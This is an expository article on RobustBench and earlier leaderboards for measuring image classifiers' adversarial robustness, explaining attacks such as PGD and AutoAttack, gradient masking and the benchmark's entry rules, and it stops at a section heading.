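# Standardized Leaderboards for Adversarial Robustness

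## What a robustness score is, and the benchmarks before RobustBench

A robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks image classifiers by how often they stay correct when someone alters the images. In some tables, an attacker searches for the most harmful alteration within a fixed limit. In others, the images have ordinary damage such as noise, blur or fog. RobustBench, the main example, dates from 2020 and covers both kinds. Researchers use its ranks to judge which training methods work, but they disagree about how far to trust them. Some defend restricted entry and one standard attack, some want a new attack for every defence, and some reject the fixed limit that the ranking depends on.

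The leaderboards exist because neural networks are easily fooled by changes to their input that a person would barely notice. Even on tasks where a network matches or beats human accuracy, an attacker can often use such changes to reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose a grey image has four pixels, with brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The two left pixels have the values 130 and 120, and the two right pixels have the values 120 and 110. A toy classifier adds the left pair, subtracts the right pair, and outputs "cat" if the result is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Here the result is 20, so the classifier outputs "cat", which is correct. An attacker darkens both left pixels by 8 and brightens both right pixels by 8. The result drops by 32 to −12, and the classifier outputs "dog". The altered image is an adversarial example, which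 is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it.

Stating the limit requires a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius (written ε), which is the largest size allowed. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, 8 in the example. The l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, here √(4 × 8²) = 16. The two norms permit different attacks, since changing a single pixel by 16 stays within an l2 radius of 16 but exceeds an l-infinity radius of 8. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 becomes 8/255. This is the common l-infinity radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of the example's four, so an attacker can combine many more small changes.

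The norm and radius are part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only its outputs. The paper recommends assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

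### Why nobody can compute the exact score

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopt, is the share on which the model is correct under every allowed change. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a classifier $f$ that gives each class $c$ a score $f_c$:

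$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\Big\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the answer stays correct under every change δ within the radius, and 0 otherwise.

For the toy classifier, the minimum is easy to find. Each pixel contributes separately and the worst possible drop is four times the radius, so the answer "cat" is safe at any l-infinity radius below 5. The minimum is harder to find for deep networks. Most of them contain ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is as simple as the toy, but $n$ units have up to $2^n$ such settings. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential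 time in the worst case. Their solver skips most of the settings in practice, and they used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Those networks take a handful of sensor readings as input, far fewer values than a photograph contains. Researchers have continued to adapt the method to the convolutional networks that process images, as recently as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

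The smallest successful perturbation is hard even to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln $n$ of the smallest one, where $n$ is the number of neurons. The proof is for perturbations measured in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

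Evaluators therefore work with bounds. If an attack defeats a model on 500 of 1,000 test images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 50%, and a better attack might lower that bound. If a certificate, a proof that no allowed change can alter the answer, covers 300 of the images, robust accuracy is at least 30%. This lower bound is the model's certified accuracy. It is unknown whether the model is robust on the other 200 images.

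The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared them for the smallest successful change to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The certified distance was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which an attack succeeded, except for networks trained for certification, where the factor stayed below 1.5. The comparison used only ten images because the tightest certificate took so much computation. Croce and colleagues chose to publish only upper bounds because, they argued, these are usually much closer to the truth. A leaderboard score therefore records how well a given attack did, and better attacks can only lower it.

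### Attacking, training and masking

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works on the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and so learn in which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full radius in that direction, once. Against the four-pixel toy, whose gradient is the same everywhere, no attack can do better. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD starts from a random point within the radius and takes many small steps of size α. After each step it pulls the image back inside the radius if necessary (the operation Π) and computes the gradient afresh:

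$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss.

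Adversarial training puts the same attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. Formally, it looks for weights that minimise the loss under the worst allowed change:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big)$$

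On CIFAR-10, a wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained normally correctly classified 95.2% of clean images but 3.5% of images altered by PGD within a radius of 8/255. With adversarial training, the same architecture scored 87.3% and 45.8%. Adversarial training thus lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and it required seven attack steps for every weight update.

They then tried several attacks on this one adversarially trained network, all at the same radius. The weights are identical in every row:

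| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy and replayed | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy and replayed | 64.2% |
| FGSM, on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

An evaluator who stopped at the second row would report a nearly invulnerable model. A network trained on FGSM examples instead of PGD examples was a worse case. It scored 95.1% under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD. It had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces.

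A weak test can also mislead because of gradient masking, where a defence hides adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks without removing them. If the toy classifier rounds each pixel value to the nearest ten before it does its sum, a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. The earlier attack still succeeds, because 122, 112, 128 and 118 round to 120, 110, 130 and 120, which gives a result of −20 and the answer "dog". Masking can also arise by accident. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD failed to find l2 adversarial examples even at a radius large enough to change which digit a person would see, but the model proved far more brittle under an attack that uses no gradients.

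*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists signs that a defense may only appear robust. One sign is that one-step attacks beat many-step ones, or black-box attacks beat white-box ones, even though the second attacker in each pair has strictly more to work with. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. A third is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation radius, which should always succeed, sometimes fails.

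### Shared evaluations from 2017 to 2020

Until 2017, whoever proposed a defence generally also chose the attack that tested it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google Brain tried to separate the two roles with a competition at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Teams submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks by 1 October 2017. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, with l-infinity radii between 4/255 and 16/255, then ran the defences on the resulting images. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

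Ranking entries by their average score was a mistake, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. The winning entry, a network that cleans the image before classification, scored 95.3% on average but 11.8% against the most effective attack against it. The entry with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, ranked 24th.

Attackers in the contest also could not inspect or query the defences. The exception was a baseline model from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), whose makers published its weights after the first round. Its accuracy averaged 77.3% but fell to 1.9% in the worst case, and the open weights probably explain much of that fall. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) later attacked the winner's cleaning method directly and reduced its accuracy from 75% to 0%, using a radius of 2/255, half the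 smallest in the contest.

The 2018 competition fixed part of this by scoring models on the worst case instead of the average over attacks. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. An attack could query each model up to 1,000 times per image but received only the predicted class. For every image, the organisers took the smallest l2 change that let any of the five best attacks succeed, and a model's score was the median of these distances. The training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) won among about 2,000 submissions, 11.41% ahead of the runner-up in mean l2 distance. One competitor's paper, *Guessing Smart* (2018), treats the top five models as the state of the art because more than 60 teams had taken part. That was reasonable at the time, but the schedule closed entries on 1 November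 2018, so no later model could displace the five. The contest also didn't test the models against attackers who had their weights.

In 2017, Mądry's group published one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10 and invited everyone to attack them. Such a challenge has no deadline and allows white-box attacks, but it compares attacks on a fixed model, so it cannot rank defences. Croce and colleagues write that researchers tested new attacks on these networks, and on those of the 2018 winners, so often that some attacks may have become specialised to them.

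Ling, Ji and colleagues built *DEEPSEC* (2019), a software platform for running many attacks against many defences. The project page, DeepSec's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that most of the results were worthless as measures of robustness. The platform computed its attacks on an undefended model and reused them against the defended ones, which is the shortcut that yields 86.0% in the table above. It also averaged results over attacks and norms, so a figure of 60% described an attacker who picks both at random. Its code was also faulty. Its FGSM attack succeeded 30.4% of the time on an MNIST model where Carlini's version reached 66%.

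Readers can check some of these faults in DEEPSEC's published numbers. On MNIST, the reported attack success rate was lower at an l-infinity radius of 0.6 than at 0.2, although the larger radius allows every change that the smaller one does. At a radius of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier could be robust.

Three further efforts came closer to a standing leaderboard. Chen and Gu ranked models with RayS, their own black-box attack, which uses only the predicted class. Models tended to score even higher under RayS than in the defences' original papers, so the attack was too weak to base a ranking on. Dong and colleagues (2020) ran many common attacks, but on CIFAR-10 they covered only three l-infinity defences and two l2 defences, and missed several of the strongest. RobustML listed claims from defence papers next to outsiders' attempts to refute them.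 It ran no attacks itself and relied on volunteers, who submitted too few evaluations, and the list fell out of date. These criticisms come from Croce and colleagues, who were presenting a competing benchmark, though they criticise RobustML for its upkeep and call the project a valuable contribution.

Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020 as a leaderboard with no closing date. It restricts which models may enter and evaluates every l-infinity and l2 entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Outsiders may submit stronger attacks on any listed model, and the table then shows the lower score beside the standard one.

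## The case for restricting entries and fixing the rules

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a ranking is meaningful only if the bounds are about equally tight for every model. In 2021, the two best CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench's l-infinity table scored 66.56% and 65.87%, so they were in the wrong order if the attack overestimated the leader's accuracy by one point more than the runner-up's. For some kinds of defence, standard attacks overestimate robust accuracy by tens of points.

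Croce and colleagues argue that a reliable comparison of a narrower set of models is more useful than an unreliable comparison of all of them. Many defences that had been reported as robust later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. This happened even when the original papers had included adaptive attacks. These defences tended to share a few features that often made standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. For models without these features, Croce and colleagues hold that one fixed attack usually gets close to the true robust accuracy. For the others, somebody has to study each defence and write an attack for it, which takes a lot of time. RobustBench's FAQ also points out that nobody can standardise a test that changes with every entry.

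A leaderboard also does more harm by listing a fragile model than by leaving out a robust one, which readers can still find in its paper. A fragile model listed at 80% robust accuracy pushes sound models down a rank, and other researchers may spend months building on a method that does not work. Peer review had not screened out such models. In the 2021 table, defences published at two leading conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020, had robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%.

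The worry that people will build defences just to beat a fixed set of attacks is older than RobustBench. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) planned a contest over pictures of birds and bicycles, with a warm-up round of three fixed attacks. They expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would survive those three attacks and fail against others. In the main contest, attackers would have each defence's code and weights and could submit any image that human judges agreed was a bird or a bicycle. A defence had to survive for 90 days to win the large prize. Such a contest needs prize money, judges and attackers who keep coming back. Croce and colleagues instead kept a fixed attack, which needs only computing time, and restricted the defences. Brown and colleagues also had some entry rules. A defence had to process at least one image a minute on a particular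 graphics card, and a review board could reject obfuscated code.

RobustBench admits a classifier only if its gradients are generally non-zero and its forward pass (the computation that turns an image into an answer) is deterministic and contains no optimisation loop.

### Gradients that are not zero in general

The gradient rule excludes defences that make the model's output flat, usually by rounding pixel values to a few levels. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that marks which thresholds the value exceeds. The gradient is almost always zero, as with the toy classifier that rounds its pixels, so PGD stays at its random starting point however many steps it takes.

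An attacker can estimate the slope from the model's outputs instead of using gradients, by raising one pixel value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the results. For a CIFAR-10 image, each estimate takes 6,144 evaluations of the model, two for each pixel value. The changes must also be large enough to affect the output. In the four-pixel toy example that rounds to the nearest ten, raising a pixel from 130 to 131 has no effect, but raising it by about 5 or more does. Croce and colleagues note that attacks of this type perform worse than those that use gradients.

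An attacker can also repair the gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, runs the real model forwards but replaces the flat step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. In the toy rounding example, the obvious substitute is no rounding, because a rounded value stays close to the original. The gradient then has the right sign for all four pixels, and one FGSM step changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog". But the attacker must know which step to replace and find a substitute that behaves like it, so a standard test cannot specify these choices for defences that do not exist yet.

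The rule includes the words "in general" because an ordinary ReLU network can also be flat at some inputs. It is meant to exclude models that are flat across large parts of the input space. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness through such flatness alone.

### A deterministic forward pass

A randomised defence makes a fresh random choice each time it classifies an image. It may add noise, drop some pixels and fill them in again, or pick one of several networks. When PGD attacks such a model, it computes each gradient on a different random draw, and a step that helps against one draw may not help against the next. The randomness also hinders black-box attacks. Many keep a change to the image if it lowers the score of the correct class, but that score may have dropped by chance.

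The usual countermeasure is Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over $K$ random draws $r_1,\dots,r_K$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x),y\big)$$

Averaging over $K$ draws takes $K$ times as much computation and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so reducing the noise tenfold requires a hundred times the computation. Croce and colleagues accept that the method often works, but by 2020 other researchers had shown that it is sometimes not enough.

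Randomness also makes the score ambiguous, because the definition of robust accuracy for deterministic models does not specify how to count an image that a model classifies correctly only some of the time. Suppose a model classifies an altered image correctly on 90% of its draws. One evaluator could give the model 0.9 for that image. Another could count the image as broken, because an attacker who may submit it 20 times will get at least one wrong answer with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

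The rule against randomness excludes some useful defences. Some of the best-known certificates depend on randomness. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the vote. RobustBench's project description says that rule-breaking defences often fail to improve robustness, and it exempts those with provable guarantees from this criticism, but the tables still exclude randomised models. A model with a certificate may enter if it obeys the rules, and the 2021 CIFAR-10 table included one, a small five-layer network with 32.64% robust accuracy.

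A later experiment supports the ban. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, using a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the training data. The combined model kept its clean accuracy, and PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced it by only a few points. Yet an attack that bypassed the masked gradients succeeded almost every time. Black-box attacks partly exposed the weakness in a single model, but no longer did so when the researchers built a set of three such models and picked one at random for each query.

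On CIFAR-10, one of these random sets, built on adversarially trained classifiers, scored 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The best l-infinity score for CIFAR-10 in RobustBench's model collection is 73.71%, so without the rule this model could have led the table despite misclassifying more than four in five images under the adaptive attack. AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, but Boytsov and colleagues point out that it contains only gradient attacks, which masking can defeat.

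The same experiment shows a limit of the rules. Each of the three models, taken alone, would qualify for entry because it is deterministic, has non-zero gradients and runs no optimisation loop. But non-zero gradients don't always help an attacker find adversarial examples. When they don't, the leaderboard has to rely on AutoAttack's black-box attack, and on a warning that appears when that attack does noticeably better than the gradient attacks.

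### No optimisation loop in the forward pass

Many test-time defences, which run an optimisation or purification step on each input when they classify, fall under the last rule. Defense-GAN, from 2018, is one that Croce and colleagues cite. It has a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image and has learned to produce normal-looking images. Given an input $x$, the defence searches for the $z$ whose image is closest to $x$, in steps of size η:

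$$z^{t+1}=z^{t}-\eta\,\nabla_z\big\|G(z^{t})-x\big\|_2^2$$

After $T$ steps, it passes $G(z^T)$ to the classifier instead of $x$. The search is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation, on the assumption that the generator cannot reproduce it.

To run PGD against this defence, an attacker needs to know how the final answer changes with $x$. Because $x$ enters at every step of the search, the gradient calculation must pass back through all $T$ steps. Each step already contains a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives and enough memory to store the whole search. The search is slow even without this calculation. If it takes 200 steps, a 100-step attack on 10,000 images requires 200 million search steps. An attacker who skips the loop when computing the gradient saves time but may get a useless direction.

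A skilled attacker instead looks for an image that the search leaves almost unchanged and that the classifier gets wrong. This requires a loss that combines both aims. An early version of the RobustBench paper, which Croce and colleagues presented at a 2021 workshop, describes attacks of this type. The terms in the combined loss and their weights depend on what the defence optimises. A loss written for Defense-GAN would be of little use against a defence that optimises something else, so RobustBench had no general attack to adopt.

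### Any architecture within these limits

RobustBench's rules restrict how a model computes its answer, but not which architecture family it belongs to. An earlier benchmark for common corruptions, by contrast, accepted only ResNet-50 models. In 2021 every model in RobustBench was a variant of ResNet or WideResNet, two related families of convolutional network, because those were the models researchers were submitting.

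The collection has since become more varied. Croce and colleagues list 29 robust ImageNet models for l-infinity attacks in the documentation for version 1.1.1 of the software, and the first 16 are all Swin, ConvNeXt or ViT models, or combinations of these. Swin and ViT are transformers, while ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design. The CIFAR-10 table also includes a network with a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation step by step. This layer repeats a calculation many times but does not search for a minimum. Other entries mix the outputs of two networks, which the rules permit as long as the mixing is not random.

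### The seven leaderboards

RobustBench began with CIFAR-10. According to RobustBench's *Releases*, version 0.2 added CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and version 1.0 added ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Both versions date from 2021. The l-infinity and l2 tables assume a white-box attacker who succeeds by causing any wrong answer, and they use the radii that were customary in earlier papers.

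| Dataset | Perturbation | Limit | Test images | Best score in the version 1.1.1 collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 10,000 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | common corruptions | 15 types, 5 severities | 10,000 | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 10,000 | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | common corruptions | 15 types, 5 severities | 10,000 | 71.08% |
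| ImageNet | l-infinity | 4/255 | 5,000, fixed | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | common corruptions | 15 types, 5 severities | 5,000, fixed | 67.55% |

An l2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 brightness levels, or a single value by 127. Common corruptions involve no attacker, and the score is the average accuracy over all corruption types and severities. Scores in different rows are therefore not comparable.

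When the radius is fixed, developers know in advance what to train against, and nobody repeats DEEPSEC's mistake of testing models under limits they weren't designed for.

ImageNet's validation set, which researchers usually use for testing, has 50,000 images, too many for an attack that takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and published the list, so that every model is tested on the same ones. With so few images, small gaps between ranks mean little. The two best ImageNet models in the l-infinity table score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. Croce and colleagues also fixed the software versions, because they found that changing them could shift a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight images. They do not expect such shifts to affect the overall ranking.

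The other compromise is that each ImageNet model may resize and crop the images as its makers choose. An attacker can change 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 442,368 in one of 384 by 384. Croce and colleagues concede that this makes the attacker's options not fully comparable across models, but they treat resolution as a design choice, like architecture. This is easier to defend under the l-infinity norm, which limits the change to each value separately, so 4/255 means the same thing at any resolution. An l2 radius would not carry over so simply, because a change of 4/255 to every value has an l2 size of about 6.1 at the lower resolution and 10.4 at the higher one.

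### From submission to score

A new entry must obey the three rules and include a checkpoint, the file that holds the trained weights, and a public paper that describes the method. The paper can be a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. If the submitter wants to keep the checkpoint private, Croce and colleagues ask for it by email and list the model without distributing it.

Submitters first run the standard evaluation themselves, then post the result through a form on the project's GitHub page. The record lists the architecture, the perturbation radius, whether training used extra data, and how many forward passes the model needs per prediction. It also lists both the robust accuracy that the original paper reported and the accuracy that AutoAttack found. For one WideResNet from 2020, these are 58% and 53.42%.

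The maintainers then rerun the evaluation, so a model's final score does not rest solely on its developers' own results. Croce and colleagues tested the procedure's repeatability by running AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 points in every case, so a gap of half a point between two models on the same test images is not due to the attack's random starting points. The scores could still be inaccurate, because the attack may miss the same weakness on every run.

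A model can appear without a checkpoint for a while if its authors have run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers mark such a result "unverified" and may remove it if the checkpoint never arrives.

Each row of an l-infinity or l2 table gives a model's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any reported attack has found. Other columns give the model's architecture, where it was published, whether it used extra training data, and any warning that AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%. The lower figure came from another attack that the model's developers had added to their own evaluation.

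Since version 1.1, RobustBench has also considered outsiders' stronger results when ranking models, so an adaptive attack can lower a model's rank as well as add a figure beside its name. Every entry faces the fixed attack, but scrutiny beyond that is uneven because outsiders choose which models to attack.

Anyone can download trained models from the leaderboard's companion model zoo and load them with two lines of code. The zoo is smaller than the leaderboard because adding a model requires its authors' permission. In 2021 it held 39 of the 63 models in the main CIFAR-10 table. It lets designers of attacks test them on a wider range of models than Mądry's CIFAR-10 network alone, on which the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points, too little to establish which was better in general.

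The model zoo also lets researchers check whether a finding holds across many models. Croce and colleagues used it to study calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most of the l-infinity models were underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21%, against 4% for an ordinarily trained network. A study of one or two models could not have established this trend, and this kind of work depends on comparable robustness scores.

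### What the authors concede

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may steer research. A leaderboard draws attention to the methods it lists, and someone choosing a project may avoid randomised or test-time defences because they cannot be listed. The researchers write that they do not want to discourage such work, but they consider the restrictions unavoidable because they see no other way to evaluate robustness reliably.

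How much this matters depends on whether the excluded defences include good ones. In the 2021 workshop version, Croce and colleagues wrote that they knew of no competitive model in any excluded category that did not also rely on standard methods such as adversarial training. The later conference version makes a narrower claim, about defences based solely on zero gradients. Both claims are weaker than they look, because these defences were excluded on the grounds that nobody can measure them reliably without great effort, so a robust one could have gone unrecognised.

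*RobustBench* presents the restrictions as temporary. It promises to lift a rule once a reliable standard test exists for the defences that rule excludes, and names test-time defences as a possible next step. It also promises to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning proves consistently stronger on many models with a similar amount of computation. The documentation for version 1.1.1, whose tables include models from 2024, still states all three rules.

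## How AutoAttack, the standard test, works

Ordinary PGD is a poor standard test because someone has to pick its step size, and the best size varies from model to model. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with versions of PGD that differed only in step size. The network's measured robust accuracy was 65.4% with steps of a tenth of the radius, but 42.2% with steps of twice the radius.

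Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the evaluator has nothing to choose. It consists of four attacks, which always run in this order:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss
3. Targeted FAB
4. Square Attack

Each attack runs only on the images that all the earlier attacks failed on. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

### A step size that adjusts itself

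The first two attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD whose only setting is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. APGD begins with steps of twice the radius, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. It shortens the steps when progress stalls, so the early iterations explore the whole range of allowed changes and the later ones refine the best point so far.

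For an l-infinity attack with step size η, one iteration is:

$$u^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+0.75\,(u^{t+1}-x^{t})+0.25\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. If a pixel rose by 4 brightness levels in the last iteration and the PGD step would now lower it by 8, APGD lowers it by 5. This damping matters most at the start, when the steps are very large.

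APGD reviews the step size only at certain checkpoints. If $w_j$ is the share of the iterations that have passed at checkpoint $j$, then $w_0=0$, $w_1=0.22$ and

$$w_{j+1}=w_j+\max\{w_j-w_{j-1}-0.03,\;0.06\}$$

Each interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

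At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, for example, the step size stays the same only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss.

APGD also halves the step size if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the highest loss so far has not risen since. This catches searches that cycle without improving. For example, if the loss rises for three steps, falls back to its starting value on the fourth and then repeats this pattern, 75% of the steps are successful but the attack makes no progress.

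After halving the step, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. At a radius of 8/255, the step starts at 16/255. If APGD halves it at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step ends at an eighth of a brightness level.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on four networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. The networks came from Mądry's group and the winners of the 2018 competition. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven step sizes. PGD's loss levelled off early for almost all of these step sizes, and APGD always lowered the networks' robust accuracy further, often in far fewer iterations.

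In a wider comparison using cross-entropy and 100 iterations, APGD gave the lowest robust accuracy on 36 of 49 models. When the attacks used the DLR loss, PGD beat APGD by more than a point only on models where steps of twice the radius worked best. One of these is the network at the start of this section, which PGD reduced to 42.2% accuracy and APGD, with the same loss, to 45.9%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that its gradient is little help, and that PGD with huge steps succeeds because it acts like a random search. The other attacks in AutoAttack are meant to cover these cases.

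### Why AutoAttack uses two losses

A network gives each class $i$ a score $f_i$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i=e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x f_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x f_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $1-p_y$ and the probabilities of all other classes are close to zero, and so is the gradient. APGD uses only the gradient's sign, so in theory it works even when the gradient is small. But computers round a small enough gradient to zero, which leaves APGD with no direction to move in.

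Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 keeps the ranking of the classes the same for every image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the second class now has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient disappears and the attack stops working.

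Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) to avoid this problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{f_y-\max_{i\ne y}f_i}{f_{\pi_1}-f_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $f_{\pi_1}$ and $f_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With the larger logits, it is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. The loss stays between −1 and 0 while the classification is correct, and becomes positive once another class is ahead. The third-largest logit is necessary because dividing by the gap between the top two would give −1 for every correctly classified image.

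An older loss, which Carlini and Wagner proposed, uses only the numerator. It doesn't use the probabilities, but rescaling the logits still changes its value.

The problem also occurred in practice on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues, where the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD had little effect. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy.

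AutoAttack originally used the DLR loss without a target, but it has used a targeted version since August 2020. For each image, it takes the nine wrong classes with the highest logits and attacks towards each one in turn. These are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 in ImageNet. For a target class $t$, the loss is:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{f_y-f_t}{f_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(f_{\pi_3}+f_{\pi_4})}$$

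The new denominator is needed because the old one would make the loss a constant −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class, leaving the attack without a gradient.

An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, even if another would be easier to reach. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted runs. The largest difference was 12.48 points. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually slightly better, but Square Attack was stronger than both.

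### FAB and Square Attack

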